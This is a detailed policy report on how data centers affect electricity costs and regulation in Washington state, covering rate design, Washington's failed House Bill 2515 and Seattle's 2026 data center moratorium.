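The same calculation works for any utility. Let *C* be its total cost before the data center arrives and *Q* its sales. Let *q* be the amount the data center buys and *c* the cost of supplying each new MWh, including any new equipment. The average price changes from *C* / *Q* to (*C* + *cq*) / (*Q* + *q*). It rises if *c* is higher than the old average price and falls if *c* is lower.

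If a separate rate for data centers, as in Recommendation 2, charged the data center exactly what it cost to serve, everyone else would keep paying $80. Households would avoid the $44 increase in the expensive case but miss the $73 saving in the cheap one. To pass on some of that saving, the utility would have to charge the data center more than *c*.

Supplying power to data centers in the Northwest seems to be getting more expensive. Utilities along the middle Columbia River told the workgroup that they had served data centers with surplus power from their own dams. They will need new supplies once that surplus is fully committed. The workgroup also found that a shortage of transmission lines makes it hard to bring in clean power from elsewhere.

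Yearly averages also hide the cost of the few hours when demand is highest. On a very cold evening or hot afternoon, a utility may have to buy power at many times the usual price. An engineering study cited in the Yakama Nation's report found that when temperatures rise, cooling an air-cooled data center can add about 55 percent to the electricity its computers use. Wind and solar plants may produce little when demand peaks. Chelan County PUD noted that wind output across the Pacific Northwest fell almost to zero in the January 2024 cold snap, as demand surged.

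Data centers that increase demand on the wholesale market can raise the price for other buyers, including utilities that serve no data centers. A separate rate for large customers does not prevent this, because it only divides one utility's costs among its own customers.

### What happens if the data center leaves

A data center that pays its share of costs for years can still leave other customers with a large bill if it closes early. Suppose a utility spends $300 million on equipment for one data center and plans to recover the money evenly over 30 years, at $10 million a year. If the data center closes after five years, it will have paid $50 million, leaving $250 million. If the utility has 100,000 households and they cover the whole amount, each owes $2,500, or $100 a year for the next 25 years.

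The actual amount could be higher because the utility would also have financing costs on the unpaid balance. It could be lower if businesses paid a share or another customer used the equipment. The utility might find a new user more quickly for a substation near an industrial park than for one built for a remote campus.

A contract can shift this risk back to the data center. Renewable Northwest's *Minority Views, Governor Ferguson’s Data Center Workgroup* (2025) called for mandatory long-term contracts that would require customers to pay for a minimum amount of power even if they used less. The group, whose members include clean energy developers and data center companies, wanted each utility to decide whether to create a separate rate class.

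Oregon's POWER Act, a 2025 law covering investor-owned utilities, requires large customers to sign ten-year contracts with minimum payments. In the example above, a customer that left after paying for ten years would still leave $200 million unrecovered, or $2,000 per household. To remove the risk completely, the utility would need a longer contract, an exit fee or more money in advance. Chelan County PUD told the workgroup that data centers should pay part of the cost of grid upgrades upfront.

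### What Bonneville's large-load rule protects

The Northwest Power Act already prevents one kind of cost shift by limiting data centers' access to cheap federal power. The limit applies to any "new large single load", which the law defines as a new or expanded facility that increases a customer's power needs by ten average megawatts or more within any 12 months. If Bonneville supplies such a load at all, the power comes from a separate pool of new resources, according to the Yakama Nation's report.

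Because the threshold is in average megawatts, a data center that uses 70 percent of its capacity would reach it with about 14 MW of capacity. The definition also seems to leave out a site that grows by less than ten average megawatts in every 12-month period, even if it eventually becomes very large.

The rule protects the region's other Bonneville customers, who would otherwise share a limited supply of cheap federal power with data centers. It does not cover the cost of a stranded substation or stop data centers from pushing up wholesale prices. It also does not limit sales from utilities' own dams, and Chelan County PUD buys no power from Bonneville.

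### Grant and Chelan counties

Data centers use about 37 percent of Grant County PUD's electricity, so any effect on household bills should be easier to find there than almost anywhere else in the state. But the workgroup's findings include no history of the PUD's household rates. Even a clear rise or fall in those rates would need careful study, because irrigation, population growth and the cost of maintaining old dams can also affect them.

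Early data centers in Grant County bought surplus hydropower and helped pay for the existing power system. But the PUD also buys wholesale power to replace hydropower it sells to technology companies. If the replacement power costs more than the companies pay, household bills could rise. The PUD's elected commissioners decide how to divide any extra cost among households, farms and data centers.

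Figures from Chelan County PUD show what a utility with surplus power could lose. About 20 percent of the electricity it produces goes to its 52,000 local customers, who together use 228 average megawatts (aMW). That implies total production of about 1,140 aMW and a surplus of about 910 aMW. The PUD sells the surplus to other utilities, including Puget Sound Energy and Avista, and uses the income to keep local rates low.

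Companies have asked the PUD for another 1,428 MW, mostly for data centers. At 70 percent use, that would be 1,000 aMW, more than the entire surplus. General manager Kirk Hudson doesn't expect all the projects to go ahead, but the PUD forecast that its total load would grow 230 percent between 2023 and 2032.

If data centers paid more for Chelan's surplus power than outside utilities do, Chelan's households would benefit. But Puget Sound Energy and Avista would have to replace the clean power they had been buying. Their customers around Puget Sound and Spokane could pay more as a result, and no rate set in Chelan would protect them.

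### Studies of past electricity prices

Most studies of past prices have found that data centers did not raise household bills much, and some have found that they lowered them. The Data Center Coalition's minority report relied on an October 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, and the consultancy Brattle. The study compared changes in average electricity prices across states from 2019 to 2024. R Street's *Study brings light to heated discussion over rising electricity bills* explains that the researchers adjusted prices for inflation and looked for correlations with several possible causes.

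Prices tended to fall in states where electricity demand grew and to rise where it shrank. Berkeley Lab's *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026) notes that large data center loads did not appear to change this pattern. Spending on transmission and local distribution accounted for most of the growth in costs, while additional power was relatively cheap.

This supports the argument about spreading fixed costs, but it is weak evidence about household bills. Companies may choose states where power is already getting cheaper, which would produce the same correlation. The study also used average prices for whole states, combining households with large businesses. For example, if households buy 4 million MWh at $100 each and a data center then buys 1 million at $60, the average price falls to $92, but households still pay $100. Berkeley Lab (2026) itself said the study was not definitive.

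*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, a June 2026 study from EPRI, dealt with both problems more directly. It used state data from 2015 to 2024 and looked at household prices separately. It estimated that doubling a state's data center capacity lowered household prices by 3.5 percent, holding household demand constant. The effect on business prices was much smaller. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Have Data Centers Caused Electricity Rate Increases?* called the EPRI study the first to estimate data centers' effect on prices with a causal method.

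EPRI's *Have data centers raised your electric bill* (2026), a summary of the research, attributes the result to economies of scale. Generation, transmission and distribution all cost less per unit as demand grows. The result is strong evidence against the claim that data centers have generally made American households pay more for electricity. But an average across states can miss a costly project at one utility, and the estimate covers a period when many utilities had spare capacity.

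Researchers at Rutgers (2026) compared electricity prices across ZIP codes and found slightly higher prices in those with data centers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The estimated effect on other areas served by the same utility was negative. The researchers called the evidence for higher bills "weak, mixed, and small in magnitude". One reason may be that utilities usually set household rates for their whole service area, which makes it hard to detect a data center's effect by comparing neighborhoods.

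*Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and Patel, 2026) reviewed more than ten recent studies for the consultancy E3. The Data Center Coalition's *New Report Finds No Evidence Data Centers are Driving Higher Residential Electricity* (2026) promoted the review's conclusion that there was no historical evidence that data centers had raised household costs under existing rates. E3 had also found no past cost shift in Virginia, the largest data center market in the world. It was more cautious about lower bills, saying that large customers can reduce other people's rates "under the right conditions".

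USAFacts' *Are AI data centers driving up your electric bill* agreed that data centers probably had not caused large increases in household electricity prices in most states through 2025, but it found some evidence that they had raised prices in particular places.

### Why the next few years may be different

Nationally, electricity prices rose faster than inflation in 2025, according to the Kleinman Center's *Is a new era of electricity prices beginning*. One year of increases doesn't prove that data centers were responsible, and Berkeley Lab's *Factors Impacting Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* put the inflation-adjusted average for 2025 only 3 percent above 2019. But Berkeley Lab also warned that past trends might not continue, citing recent price changes in PJM, the grid operator for an area stretching from New Jersey to Illinois.

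Goodnight (2026) estimated in *Ohioans are Bankrolling Data Centers and Facing Skyrocketing Electric Bills* that demand from data centers would add about $70 to an average family's monthly bill in Ohio, which is in PJM's area. The estimate comes from the advocacy group Innovation Ohio and refers to charges that families "will face", so it doesn't contradict studies of what people paid before 2025. It is far higher than a more detailed model's estimate of the increase in Texas.

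*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models the effect of 371 announced data center projects in Texas, which together would use up to 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In one representative case, the projects raised household costs by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $180 a year for a household using 11 MWh. Higher wholesale prices caused 68 percent of the increase, and transmission charges caused the other 32 percent.

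The increase fell to 0.92 cents when the model allowed new gas plants near the data centers, and rose to 1.87 cents when data centers did not share the cost of transmission. Making data centers pay for transmission therefore helps households, but adding enough supply helps them more.

The numbers for Washington would probably differ because Texas has a competitive wholesale market, while many Washington utilities own dams or have long-term contracts that protect them from changes in market prices. Utilities that need to buy extra power have less protection. In November 2026 Ferguson said that data centers "must not increase costs for existing ratepayers", according to the Washington Governor's Office. The Texas study suggests that a special rate for data centers would not be enough to keep that promise if supply fell behind demand.

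### The minority reports

The Data Center Coalition disputed the workgroup's finding that data centers create financial risks for other customers. Besides the Berkeley Lab study, it cited an estimate from the California utility PG&E that 10 gigawatts of new data center demand could reduce average electricity costs by more than 10 percent. It also cited Georgia Power, which credited large customers with helping it freeze rates for three years. These examples show that growth can help other customers, but both come from companies that profit from selling more power. Georgia Power's freeze applies to its base rate, which is only part of a customer's bill.

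The coalition said its members were "fully committed" to paying their full cost of service, and that regulators could ensure this with ordinary rate-making. It strongly opposed letting utilities refuse service to data centers. It argued that utilities have local monopolies in exchange for serving everyone who asks, and that an exception for one industry would set a dangerous precedent.

Baker called the recommendations "a decent start" and wanted the state to go further. He supported applying Recommendation 2 to consumer-owned utilities, which Oregon's law does not cover, because many of Washington's data centers are in their territory. He also wanted the new rates to apply to existing data centers. That would prevent companies that arrived early from keeping an advantage, but it could also change the terms on which they had invested.

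Rybarik supported all eight recommendations. He wrote that the UTC already had the authority to create protections for customers of investor-owned utilities, though legislators might want to set the policy themselves.

Chelan County PUD agreed that large customers should pay their share and said it already charged them for direct connection costs. It opposed Recommendation 2 because it wanted its locally elected commissioners, not the state, to decide the terms. Local control is the main argument against a statewide rule, because utilities have very different power supplies and a contract that works for Puget Sound Energy may not suit a district with its own dams. But if each utility sets its own terms, developers can look for the one with the weakest protections.

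The PUD also opposed letting data centers buy power directly from the market. The data centers would still need transmission lines to deliver the electricity, even if other customers were spared the cost of new power plants. Hudson warned that local utilities would have to compete with global technology companies for the limited space on those lines. Rybarik thought direct purchases could be useful in some cases but advised against making them the rule.

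The two sides were furthest apart on whether data centers should have to use less power in an emergency. Rybarik cited Duke University research that found the US grid could take on nearly 100 gigawatts of new demand if large customers were flexible about when they used power. The workgroup recommended only incentives for this flexibility, while Baker wanted mandatory cuts during emergencies, as in Texas.

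The Data Center Coalition replied that data centers cannot shut down because their contracts require them to run 99.999 percent of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. They would have to switch to backup generators, which could violate their air permits. Switching could relieve the grid without interrupting service, but it might expose people nearby to more exhaust.

Unions were also wary of rules aimed at a single industry. Climate Jobs Washington and the state's building trades council called data centers one of their only consistent sources of well-paid union construction work. Yet they too proposed a statewide tariff that would stop all large electricity users from passing costs to other customers. By the end of 2025, groups that disagreed about much else supported that principle. The workgroup had left the size threshold and the contract terms undecided, and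 Doglio's House Bill 2515 took up both in January 2026.

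## House Bill 2515 and its defeat, January to March 2026

House Bill 2515 would have required data centers of 20 megawatts or more to sign contracts of at least ten years. Doglio and 15 other House Democrats introduced it on January 15, 2026. Senator Sharon Shewmake sponsored a companion, Senate Bill 6171, which had its hearing on January 23, according to Washington Senate Democrats' *Bill protecting ratepayers, ensuring electrical grid reliability, guiding responsible data center development* (2026). The Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report SB 6171* (2026) lists 11 cosponsors, including Victoria Hunt, who now plans to sponsor the 2027 rules with Doglio. The Senate bill stalled in the Senate Ways and Means Committee in February, and legislators worked on the House version instead.

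Legislators rewrote the bill several times in seven weeks. *Second Substitute House Bill 2515* (Washington State Legislature, 2026) still had most of the original rules when the House Appropriations Committee approved it on February 9, and the 2027 proposal may well start from those rules.

### Which data centers it covered

The bill applied to any data center whose electricity contract allowed it to draw 20 MW or more, even if it normally used less. Adjacent buildings under common ownership or control counted as one facility, so a company could not have escaped the rules by dividing a campus into 15 MW buildings. It could still have built several 15 MW data centers in different places.

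The bill identified data centers by industry code 518210, which covers data processing, web hosting and related services. A factory that used as much electricity was exempt.

### Rates and contracts

Each utility serving a covered data center would have had to propose a separate tariff or policy for these customers by October 1, 2026. The UTC would then have had ten months to rule on proposals from investor-owned utilities, and the boards of consumer-owned utilities would have had the same time to approve theirs. The terms would have had to keep data centers from shifting costs to other customers or leaving those customers with stranded assets.

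A data center would have paid the full cost of its service, including studies, its grid connection, power supply, transmission, local wires and CCA allowances. It would also have had to post collateral and pay enough to recover the cost of its equipment, however little power it used. If it left early, defaulted or closed permanently, it would have owed an exit fee covering the remaining costs.

In the earlier example, a data center closed after five years and left $250 million unpaid on its equipment. A ten-year contract at $10 million a year would reduce that only to $200 million. An exit fee covering all remaining costs would reduce it to zero if the company could pay, and collateral would protect the utility if the company couldn't.

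The original version of the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2515* (2026) suggested that a data center pay for at least 85 percent of its projected demand, and pay five years of minimum bills if it closed. If the minimum bill in the example covered only equipment, it would be $8.5 million a year and the exit fee would be $42.5 million, leaving about $208 million for other customers to pay. The February version had no fixed formula, but it would have protected those customers better in this case because the fee had to match the actual remaining cost.

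The original bill also suggested collateral equal to half the total minimum charges over the contract, another $42.5 million in the example. Companies with strong credit ratings and enough cash would have been exempt. In practice, the largest technology companies would have qualified for the exemption, and the collateral would have applied mainly to smaller developers, who are probably more likely to fail.

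The February version let a utility leave out any of the listed terms if it explained in writing why the term would not help protect other customers. An investor-owned utility had to send its explanation to the UTC, while a consumer-owned utility only had to send it to its own board, which also approved the tariff. This preserved much of the local control that Chelan County PUD wanted, but a board eager to attract data centers could have approved weak terms.

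Data centers opening on or after August 1, 2027, would have had to accept the new terms to get power. Existing data centers would have come under the terms on January 1, 2028, but those with a contract could have kept it until it expired or the parties renegotiated it. The original bill would have ended this exemption for existing contracts on January 1, 2028. The later version would instead have let a utility reopen an old contract if the utility was not recovering its full costs.

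### Prices at times of high demand

The original bill would have made data centers pay real-time wholesale prices. If the price reached $1,000 per megawatt-hour for ten hours during a cold snap, a data center drawing 70 MW would use 700 megawatt-hours, costing the utility $700,000. At a flat rate of $60 per megawatt-hour, the data center would pay $42,000, and the utility would have to recover the other $658,000 through higher rates later, partly from households. With real-time pricing, the data center would pay the whole $700,000 and have a strong reason to use less.

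The February version required prices that reflected the cost of serving the data center and conditions on the grid, but let each utility decide whether to use real-time prices. A utility could, for example, have charged a higher fixed rate for winter evenings. That would have been easier for a company to budget for but less accurate in a crisis.

The bill would also have required data centers to make at least 2 percent of their maximum load flexible, or 2 MW for a 100 MW facility. The owner could have enrolled the facility in a program that reduces its electricity use when the utility asks, or paid for an equal reduction by other customers. If briefly turning off water heaters saved one kilowatt per home, a 2 MW reduction would take 2,000 homes. Under either option, the reduction would not have been allowed to increase the use of diesel generators.

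### Clean power from new plants

The bill's clean power rule would have applied to data centers that opened after July 1, 2026, and to older ones that expanded by at least 20 MW or 20,000 square feet of server space. Starting in 2031, owners would have had to certify that at least 80 percent of their electricity in the previous year came from renewable or other non-emitting plants that began operating in 2026 or later. From 2046, all of it would have had to be certified as clean. Because each certificate covered the previous year, the targets would have applied to electricity used in 2030 and 2045, the same years as CETA's targets.

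For a 100 MW data center running at 70 percent of capacity, at least 490,560 megawatt-hours would have had to come from new clean plants in 2030, an average of 56 MW. A wind farm averaging 35 percent of its maximum output would need a capacity of 160 MW to supply that much.

Requiring new power plants matters because when a data center uses existing hydropower, other customers need electricity from another source. If that source is natural gas, total emissions rise even though the data center's own electricity is clean.

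The bill would have required data center owners to buy renewable power together with its renewable energy credit, a certificate for one megawatt-hour of renewable electricity, so they could not have run on fossil power and bought credits separately. But the energy target was a yearly total, so a data center could have used more clean power in spring and less in January.

The 80 percent target also applied to a data center's "capacity requirements", but the bill gave no method for measuring them. The term normally means having enough power available when demand is highest. Under a strict reading, wind farms alone probably could not have met the rule, so owners might have needed batteries or another dependable source. The bill set no fine for missing either target.

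Puget Sound Energy supported the bill's intent but said it did not address growing competition for clean power. Amazon had just outbid the utility for a large solar farm in Oregon, according to *How Washington state lawmakers are trying to regulate data centers* (Ford, 2026). A rule requiring data centers to find new clean power could make this competition worse, but it could also lead developers to build more plants if they can get permits and space on transmission lines.

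### Free pollution allowances

Utilities would no longer have received free CCA allowances for the electricity they sold to covered data centers. The data centers would have paid for the allowances, because the tariffs had to include their cost.

A 100 MW data center running entirely on unspecified power would need about 268,000 allowances a year, which would cost $13.4 million at an assumed price of $50 each. If it met the 80 percent target and bought unspecified power for the rest, it would need about 53,600 allowances, costing $2.7 million. Together, the two rules would have given data centers both a legal and a financial reason to use clean power.

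### Public reports, duplicate requests and labor

The bill would have required anyone planning a covered data center to publish a sustainability report by the time they first applied for a permit, so that local officials would have it before deciding whether to approve the project. The report would have had to forecast energy and water use for three years and show that the site had enough water. Existing data centers would have had until January 1, 2027, to publish theirs, and all reports would have had to be updated every three years.

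Owners would also have filed a public report with the Department of Ecology each year, covering:

- daily water use, peak use and any wastewater discharged from the site
- the type of cooling system, along with the refrigerants used, leaked and recovered
- monthly electricity use, peak demand and the source of the power
- emissions of regulated air pollutants, with all air permits and applications

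The Data Center Coalition objected most to reporting cooling information. Its vice president of state policy, Dan Diorio, told Ford that cooling technology was "very much a competitive edge" and that companies should not have to disclose it. That concern is reasonable for design details, but less so for total water use. A new bill could require companies to report the water and leak figures but not their cooling system specifications.

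The bill would also have required developers seeking power for a project to disclose any similar request in another balancing authority, an area where one operator keeps electricity supply and demand equal. Several utilities can share a balancing authority, so a developer could have asked two of them to power the same project without disclosing it.

The labor clause required union-negotiated project agreements, prevailing wages and apprentices for work on a data center's own power system, such as on-site solar panels or batteries. It did not cover construction of the data center itself, although projects using the state tax exemption already had to meet similar labor standards.

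### How the House changed the bill

The bill passed the House Environment and Energy Committee 11 to 9 on February 2 and the Appropriations Committee 16 to 12 a week later, according to LegiScan's *WA HB2515* (2026). Appropriations removed an annual fee of half a cent per kilowatt-hour, its most expensive change for the state. A 100 MW data center would have paid about $3.1 million a year. The money would have supported higher education and home weatherization for low-income families.

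Officials expected the fee to raise more than $30 million a year. At half a cent per kilowatt-hour, the fee would raise $30 million only if the covered data centers used about 6 million megawatt-hours. EPRI estimated that all of Washington's data centers, including those too small for the bill to cover, used less than that in 2023, so officials seem to have assumed considerable growth.

Representative Mary Dye, a Republican, proposed the amendment that removed the fee, arguing that a tax on data centers would drive investment away from communities with few other opportunities. Representative April Berg, a Democrat, had filed an identical amendment and withdrew it so that Dye's could pass. Berg and another Democrat, Larry Springer, still voted against the bill, along with every Republican on the committee.

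The committee also moved the deadline for fully clean power from 2035 to 2045. Doglio backed this change, which matched the state's existing deadline for utilities. The requirement for 80 percent new clean power in 2030 stayed in place.

The House passed the bill on February 14 by 51 votes to 41, one vote more than it needed, with six members excused. Before the final vote, the House seems to have removed two of the strongest protections and added a tax break. The Senate energy committee's amendment, the Washington State Legislature's *E2SHB 2515* (2026), differs from the February 9 text in these three ways but does not include them in its list of changes, so they were almost certainly made on the House floor.

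| Provision | House Appropriations, February 9 | House-passed bill, February 14 | Senate energy committee, late February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power cuts in an emergency | Required | Removed | Apparently restored |
| Consumer-owned utilities' explicit right to refuse service | Included | Removed | Not restored |
| First year without free allowances for data center load | 2027 | 2029 | 2028 |
| Sales tax exemption for new data centers in Spokane County | None | Added | Kept |

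The original bill required utilities to limit service to data centers that would make power less reliable or less affordable for other customers. The February 9 version instead let consumer-owned utilities refuse to serve them. Removing that clause did not necessarily require utilities to accept every data center, since the bill preserved any other powers they had. But a utility that refused one would have had less legal protection if the company sued.

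The tax break was for a county east of the Cascades with at least 500,000 people and a border with another state. Only Spokane County fits that description. The workgroup had narrowly rejected a wider exemption for six counties, including Spokane. The state could have issued one certificate a year until July 2030, covering the first set of servers and electrical equipment but not diesel generators. Meanwhile, the Legislature was working on Senate Bill 6231 to cut the existing exemptions.

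The disclosure rule for duplicate power requests also changed. A group that included utilities and data center companies would have written the standards by January 2027, giving the industry a say in what it had to disclose. But the revised rule would also have closed a gap by covering similar requests within the same balancing authority.

### Singling out one industry

Diorio argued that the bill unfairly targeted data centers, because some semiconductor plants and food processors use just as much electricity. The objection is sound with respect to utility costs, which depend on how much power a customer needs, when it needs it and what equipment it requires. A large factory that closes early can leave a utility with an unused substation, just as a data center can.

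The sponsors' main answer, in the bill's statement of purpose, was that data centers would be the largest source of expected growth in the Northwest's electricity demand. They also considered the industry's future unusually uncertain. These are good reasons to regulate data centers first, but not to exempt other customers of the same size. The original bill directed utility regulators to consider similar terms for similar industries in the future, but the February version dropped that instruction. A rate for every new customer above 20 MW would resolve the objection, though manufacturers would probably oppose it too.

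Opponents also argued that utilities could already make large customers pay their costs, according to *Washington Legislature Punts Comprehensive Data Center Legislation to Next Year* (2026), an analysis by the Seattle law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Many utilities seem to have that power, but the bill would have required them to use it and to publish the terms.

### Competition with other states

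Microsoft came out against the bill late, at the Ways and Means hearing. Its lobbyist, Lauren McDonald, called the bill "uniquely anti-competitive" and asked the committee not to advance it without significant changes. Amazon did not testify, but it also lobbied for changes, according to GeekWire. Industry lobbyists said the rules were too detailed and could drive data centers out of Washington, according to *State Lawmaker*, a Seattle Times story republished by Government Technology.

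Doglio replied that it was "easy for big tech to make big promises in a press release" but that the commitment disappeared when states asked for accountability. Zach Baker of the NW Energy Coalition told the Columbia Basin Herald that many of the companies had voluntarily adopted very similar climate goals, then opposed putting them into law. Microsoft, for example, had promised in 2020 that by 2030 it would remove more carbon than it emits.

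The companies' position is less contradictory than this suggests. A company can meet a global climate goal by buying clean power or removing carbon wherever that is cheapest, while House Bill 2515 would have required new clean power for each new data center in Washington, which could have cost more. The argument is weaker against the contract terms, because a company that intends to pay its full costs loses little by promising to do so. Collateral and exit fees would have cost an honest and successful company something, but much less than they would have cost a company that left early.

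Neither side published an estimate of how much the whole bill would have added to the cost of a data center, so it is hard to judge how many projects Washington would have lost. Puget Sound Energy's experience suggests that clean power would have been the largest uncertainty.

### Emergency cuts and diesel generators

The February 9 version would have required data centers to reduce their load when a utility asked them to during an energy emergency, meaning a shortage that posed "a clear and foreseeable danger" to public health, safety or welfare. The Bonneville Power Administration could also have asked for cuts under its emergency plans for the Columbia River dams. Supporters said the requirement would protect vulnerable people during heat waves. A utility that runs short of power may have to cut off whole neighborhoods if large customers don't reduce their use.

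McDonald said the rule would force data centers onto backup generators and put services for hospitals and emergency dispatchers at risk. Diorio told Ford that "data centers can't just turn the internet off". Diorio's remark overstates what the bill required, because the original text covered only electricity from the utility. A data center could have kept its servers running on its own power, as in an ordinary outage. This would have added some risk, because generators can fail and a data center already using its backup has less to fall back on.

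The more serious problem is diesel exhaust. The ban on extra diesel use applied only to the 2 percent of load that had to be flexible. In an emergency, a 100 MW data center could have cut its 2 MW without diesel and then run diesel generators to replace the rest of its usual grid power.

In a ten-hour emergency, a data center using 70 MW would need 700 megawatt-hours from its generators. Running them for 100 hours a year would produce 7,000 megawatt-hours, only about 1 percent of its annual electricity use. But people living nearby would breathe the exhaust, and in a place like Quincy it would come from many sites at once. Emergencies are most likely in extreme heat or cold.

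Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring batteries or cleaner generators, or by asking data centers to postpone work such as training AI models, which can usually stop for a few hours. A rule that distinguished this work from urgent work, such as running a hospital's records system, would be harder to write and enforce, because one building may do both and the utility can't see which is which. Without such a rule, the state must choose between more diesel exhaust near data centers and a higher risk of blackouts elsewhere. Since a blackout in extreme weather can kill people, a few hours of diesel exhaust is probably less harmful, as long as emergencies stay rare.

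Davis Wright Tremaine expected whether data centers deserve some protection from cuts to remain a central question in later debates. The House had apparently dropped the emergency rule, but Senator Liz Lovelett proposed restoring it in an amendment also titled *E2SHB 2515* (2026). The energy committee seems to have agreed, because Microsoft was still objecting to the rule at the next hearing.

### The end in Ways and Means

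The Senate energy committee approved the bill 7 to 2 on February 24. Ways and Means held a hearing on February 27 and scheduled a vote for March 2, the deadline for fiscal committees, but never held the vote. The Washington State Legislature's *Committee Documents* (2026) for that day mark the bill "NO ACTION" and list seven amendments that the committee did not consider.

News reports differ on some of these details. Masood (2026) reported that the bill died on March 9, a week after the date in the official record. The Columbia Basin Herald wrote that the bill had not received a hearing before the deadline, although it quoted McDonald's testimony from that hearing.

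One of the seven amendments, from Senator Manka Dhingra, would have dropped the requirement for data centers to develop their own clean power and relied on CETA's rules instead. This might have removed much of the bill's environmental effect. Dhingra is a Democrat from Redmond, where Microsoft has its headquarters. Washington State Standard's *It's lights out for Washington legislature's effort to regulate data centers* (2026) reported that her version was likely to pass if the committee voted. The committee never adopted her amendment, although some accounts describe the clean power requirement as already gone when the bill died.

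Shewmake said the Senate did not have enough votes to pass the bill, so the committee let it die. "We just got outgunned," she told The Seattle Times. Because there was no vote, the public record does not show which senators would have opposed it.

Lobbying by technology companies was clearly important, but the claim that it decided the outcome comes mainly from the bill's sponsors. Labor unions and local governments that benefit from data centers also testified against the bill, according to GeekWire, while environmental groups, tribal nations and ratepayer advocates supported it. The bill had only one vote to spare in the House, so it had little room to lose support from any of these groups.

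### What passed instead

The Legislature did pass Senate Bill 5982, a narrower clean energy measure. Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in March that the bill clarified that large customers, including data centers, must meet the same clean energy deadlines as utilities. The firm expected Ferguson to sign it. The UTC would set reporting requirements for these customers to show their compliance.

This law partly addresses the concern that data centers might avoid CETA by getting power from somewhere other than their local utility. But House Bill 2515 would have required data centers to use power from newly built plants, and the shared deadlines do not, so a company could meet them with existing hydropower. The law also has no equivalent of the failed bill's rules on contracts, exit fees or emergency cuts.

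On March 4, two days after the bill died, the White House announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Major technology companies agreed to pay for the additional electricity production their AI data centers need, to protect consumers from price increases. GeekWire noted that House Bill 2515 would have written that commitment into state law.

The pledge commits companies to a goal that nearly everyone in Washington's debate already shared. Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as a promise about the cost of producing more electricity. It is less clear who would pay for a new transmission line, or for a substation after the data center it served has closed. Even a company that paid for its own power plant could raise wholesale prices for others if the plant opened years after the data center.

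A pledge also gives a utility much less to enforce than a signed contract does. Under House Bill 2515, a utility could have used a departing company's collateral to pay the exit fee. With only a pledge, the utility would have to negotiate similar terms itself, which a small public utility district may find difficult with a company as large as Microsoft or Amazon.

Doglio said she would try again in 2027. Shewmake, who was not running for reelection, compared the effort to the Climate Commitment Act, which took a decade to pass. Baker warned that companies would keep building data centers in the meantime, and that new rules would be harder to impose once the centers were running.

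## Moratoria in Washington cities and in other states, April to August 2026

In April 2026, less than six weeks after House Bill 2515 died, The Seattle Times reported that four companies wanted to build five large data centers on Seattle City Light's system. The city had few rules for such projects, and a councilmember told PBS's *The Newsfeed* that its land-use code did not define a data center. On June 9 the Seattle City Council voted to stop taking applications, and by the fall about a dozen Washington cities and counties had adopted moratoria.

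### The five proposals in Seattle

The five data centers would have had a combined maximum demand of 369 MW. Several accounts, including Axios (2026), described this as about a third of Seattle's average power use, which compares the data centers' maximum demand with the city's average. If the data centers drew an average of 70 percent of that maximum, they would use about 258 MW, or roughly a quarter of Seattle's average of about 1,000 MW.

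Two of the companies soon withdrew. The other two, Equinix and Prologis, were still considering two sites in SoDo, an industrial district south of downtown, and one in Tukwila, according to *Seattle Advances Data Center Moratorium, Amid Public Backlash* (Sundberg, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine placed all five proposals within Seattle's city limits, but Tukwila is a separate city that buys its power from City Light. Seattle can't refuse a building permit there, so a Seattle moratorium could stop at most two of the three remaining projects.

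City Light had signed nondisclosure agreements with the companies, so residents learned of the plans from the newspaper. Three activist groups (350 Seattle, Troublemakers and the local Democratic Socialists of America) organized an email campaign, and on April 18 Mayor Katie Wilson suggested a moratorium. By the day of the vote, councilmembers had received more than 98,000 emails, according to GeekWire. More than 50 people testified that day, none in favor of data centers, and many wanted a permanent ban.

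### What Seattle's ordinance does

Councilmember Eddie Lin and Council President Joy Hollingsworth sponsored the moratorium, which passed 9 to 0. Wilson signed it on June 11, according to Seattle City Council's *Ordinance 127447* (2026). It lasts 365 days, until June 11, 2027, unless the council extends it or ends it early.

The City of Seattle's *An ordinance relating to land use and zoning* (2026) bars applications for data centers with a capacity of more than 20 megavolt-amperes (MVA). This unit measures the total power that electrical equipment must carry, some of which does no useful work, so a 20 MVA connection can deliver at most 20 MW. The threshold is close to the one in House Bill 2515. Unlike the state bill, however, the ordinance has no rule for counting adjacent buildings together, so a developer might try to split a large project into several smaller ones.

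Smaller data centers can still apply, and existing ones can each expand by up to 20 MVA. If all of Seattle's roughly 30 data centers expanded by the full amount, they would add about 600 MVA, far more than the five proposals that alarmed the city. The exemption therefore leaves considerable room for growth, though that much is unlikely within a year.

Lin defended the exemption, saying the smaller sites process data for 911 call centers, hospitals and cancer research, according to Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework*. Bauer (2026) notes in *How Can Local Governments Prepare for Data Centers?* that waste heat from a nearby data center also warms Amazon's Seattle headquarters. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft runs a data center in the city, so the moratorium mainly affects developers that lease space to other companies.

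The ordinance came with a work plan for permanent rules:

| Due | City department | Assignment |
|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2026 | Seattle City Light | Rates and policies that keep data centers from raising other customers' electricity bills |
| October 30, 2026 | Seattle Public Utilities | The same for water bills, considering the use of non-drinking water for cooling |
| January 2027 | Construction and Inspections | Zoning and building standards, possibly including minimum spacing, for a council vote by March |
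| February 1, 2027 | Sustainability and Environment | A community benefits framework covering noise, fuel for backup generators, labor standards and public reporting |

A companion resolution from Councilmember Debora Juarez ordered studies of the effects on the grid, water, jobs and public health. Some of the community benefits may be voluntary. Ben Jones of 350 Seattle told Sundberg that the industry often offers voluntary agreements in place of taxes and ordinary enforcement.

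Electricity rates may matter more than zoning in the long run, because City Light's rates also apply to its customers outside Seattle, including any data center in Tukwila. The Seattle City Council said in its announcement, *Councilmembers introducing moratorium on data centers in Seattle*, that its ordinance on 2027 and 2028 rates would create a separate rate for new large customers. City Light was also planning to make data centers find their own power and pay for grid upgrades, according to *Washington Moratoria* (2026), an inventory of local construction halts.

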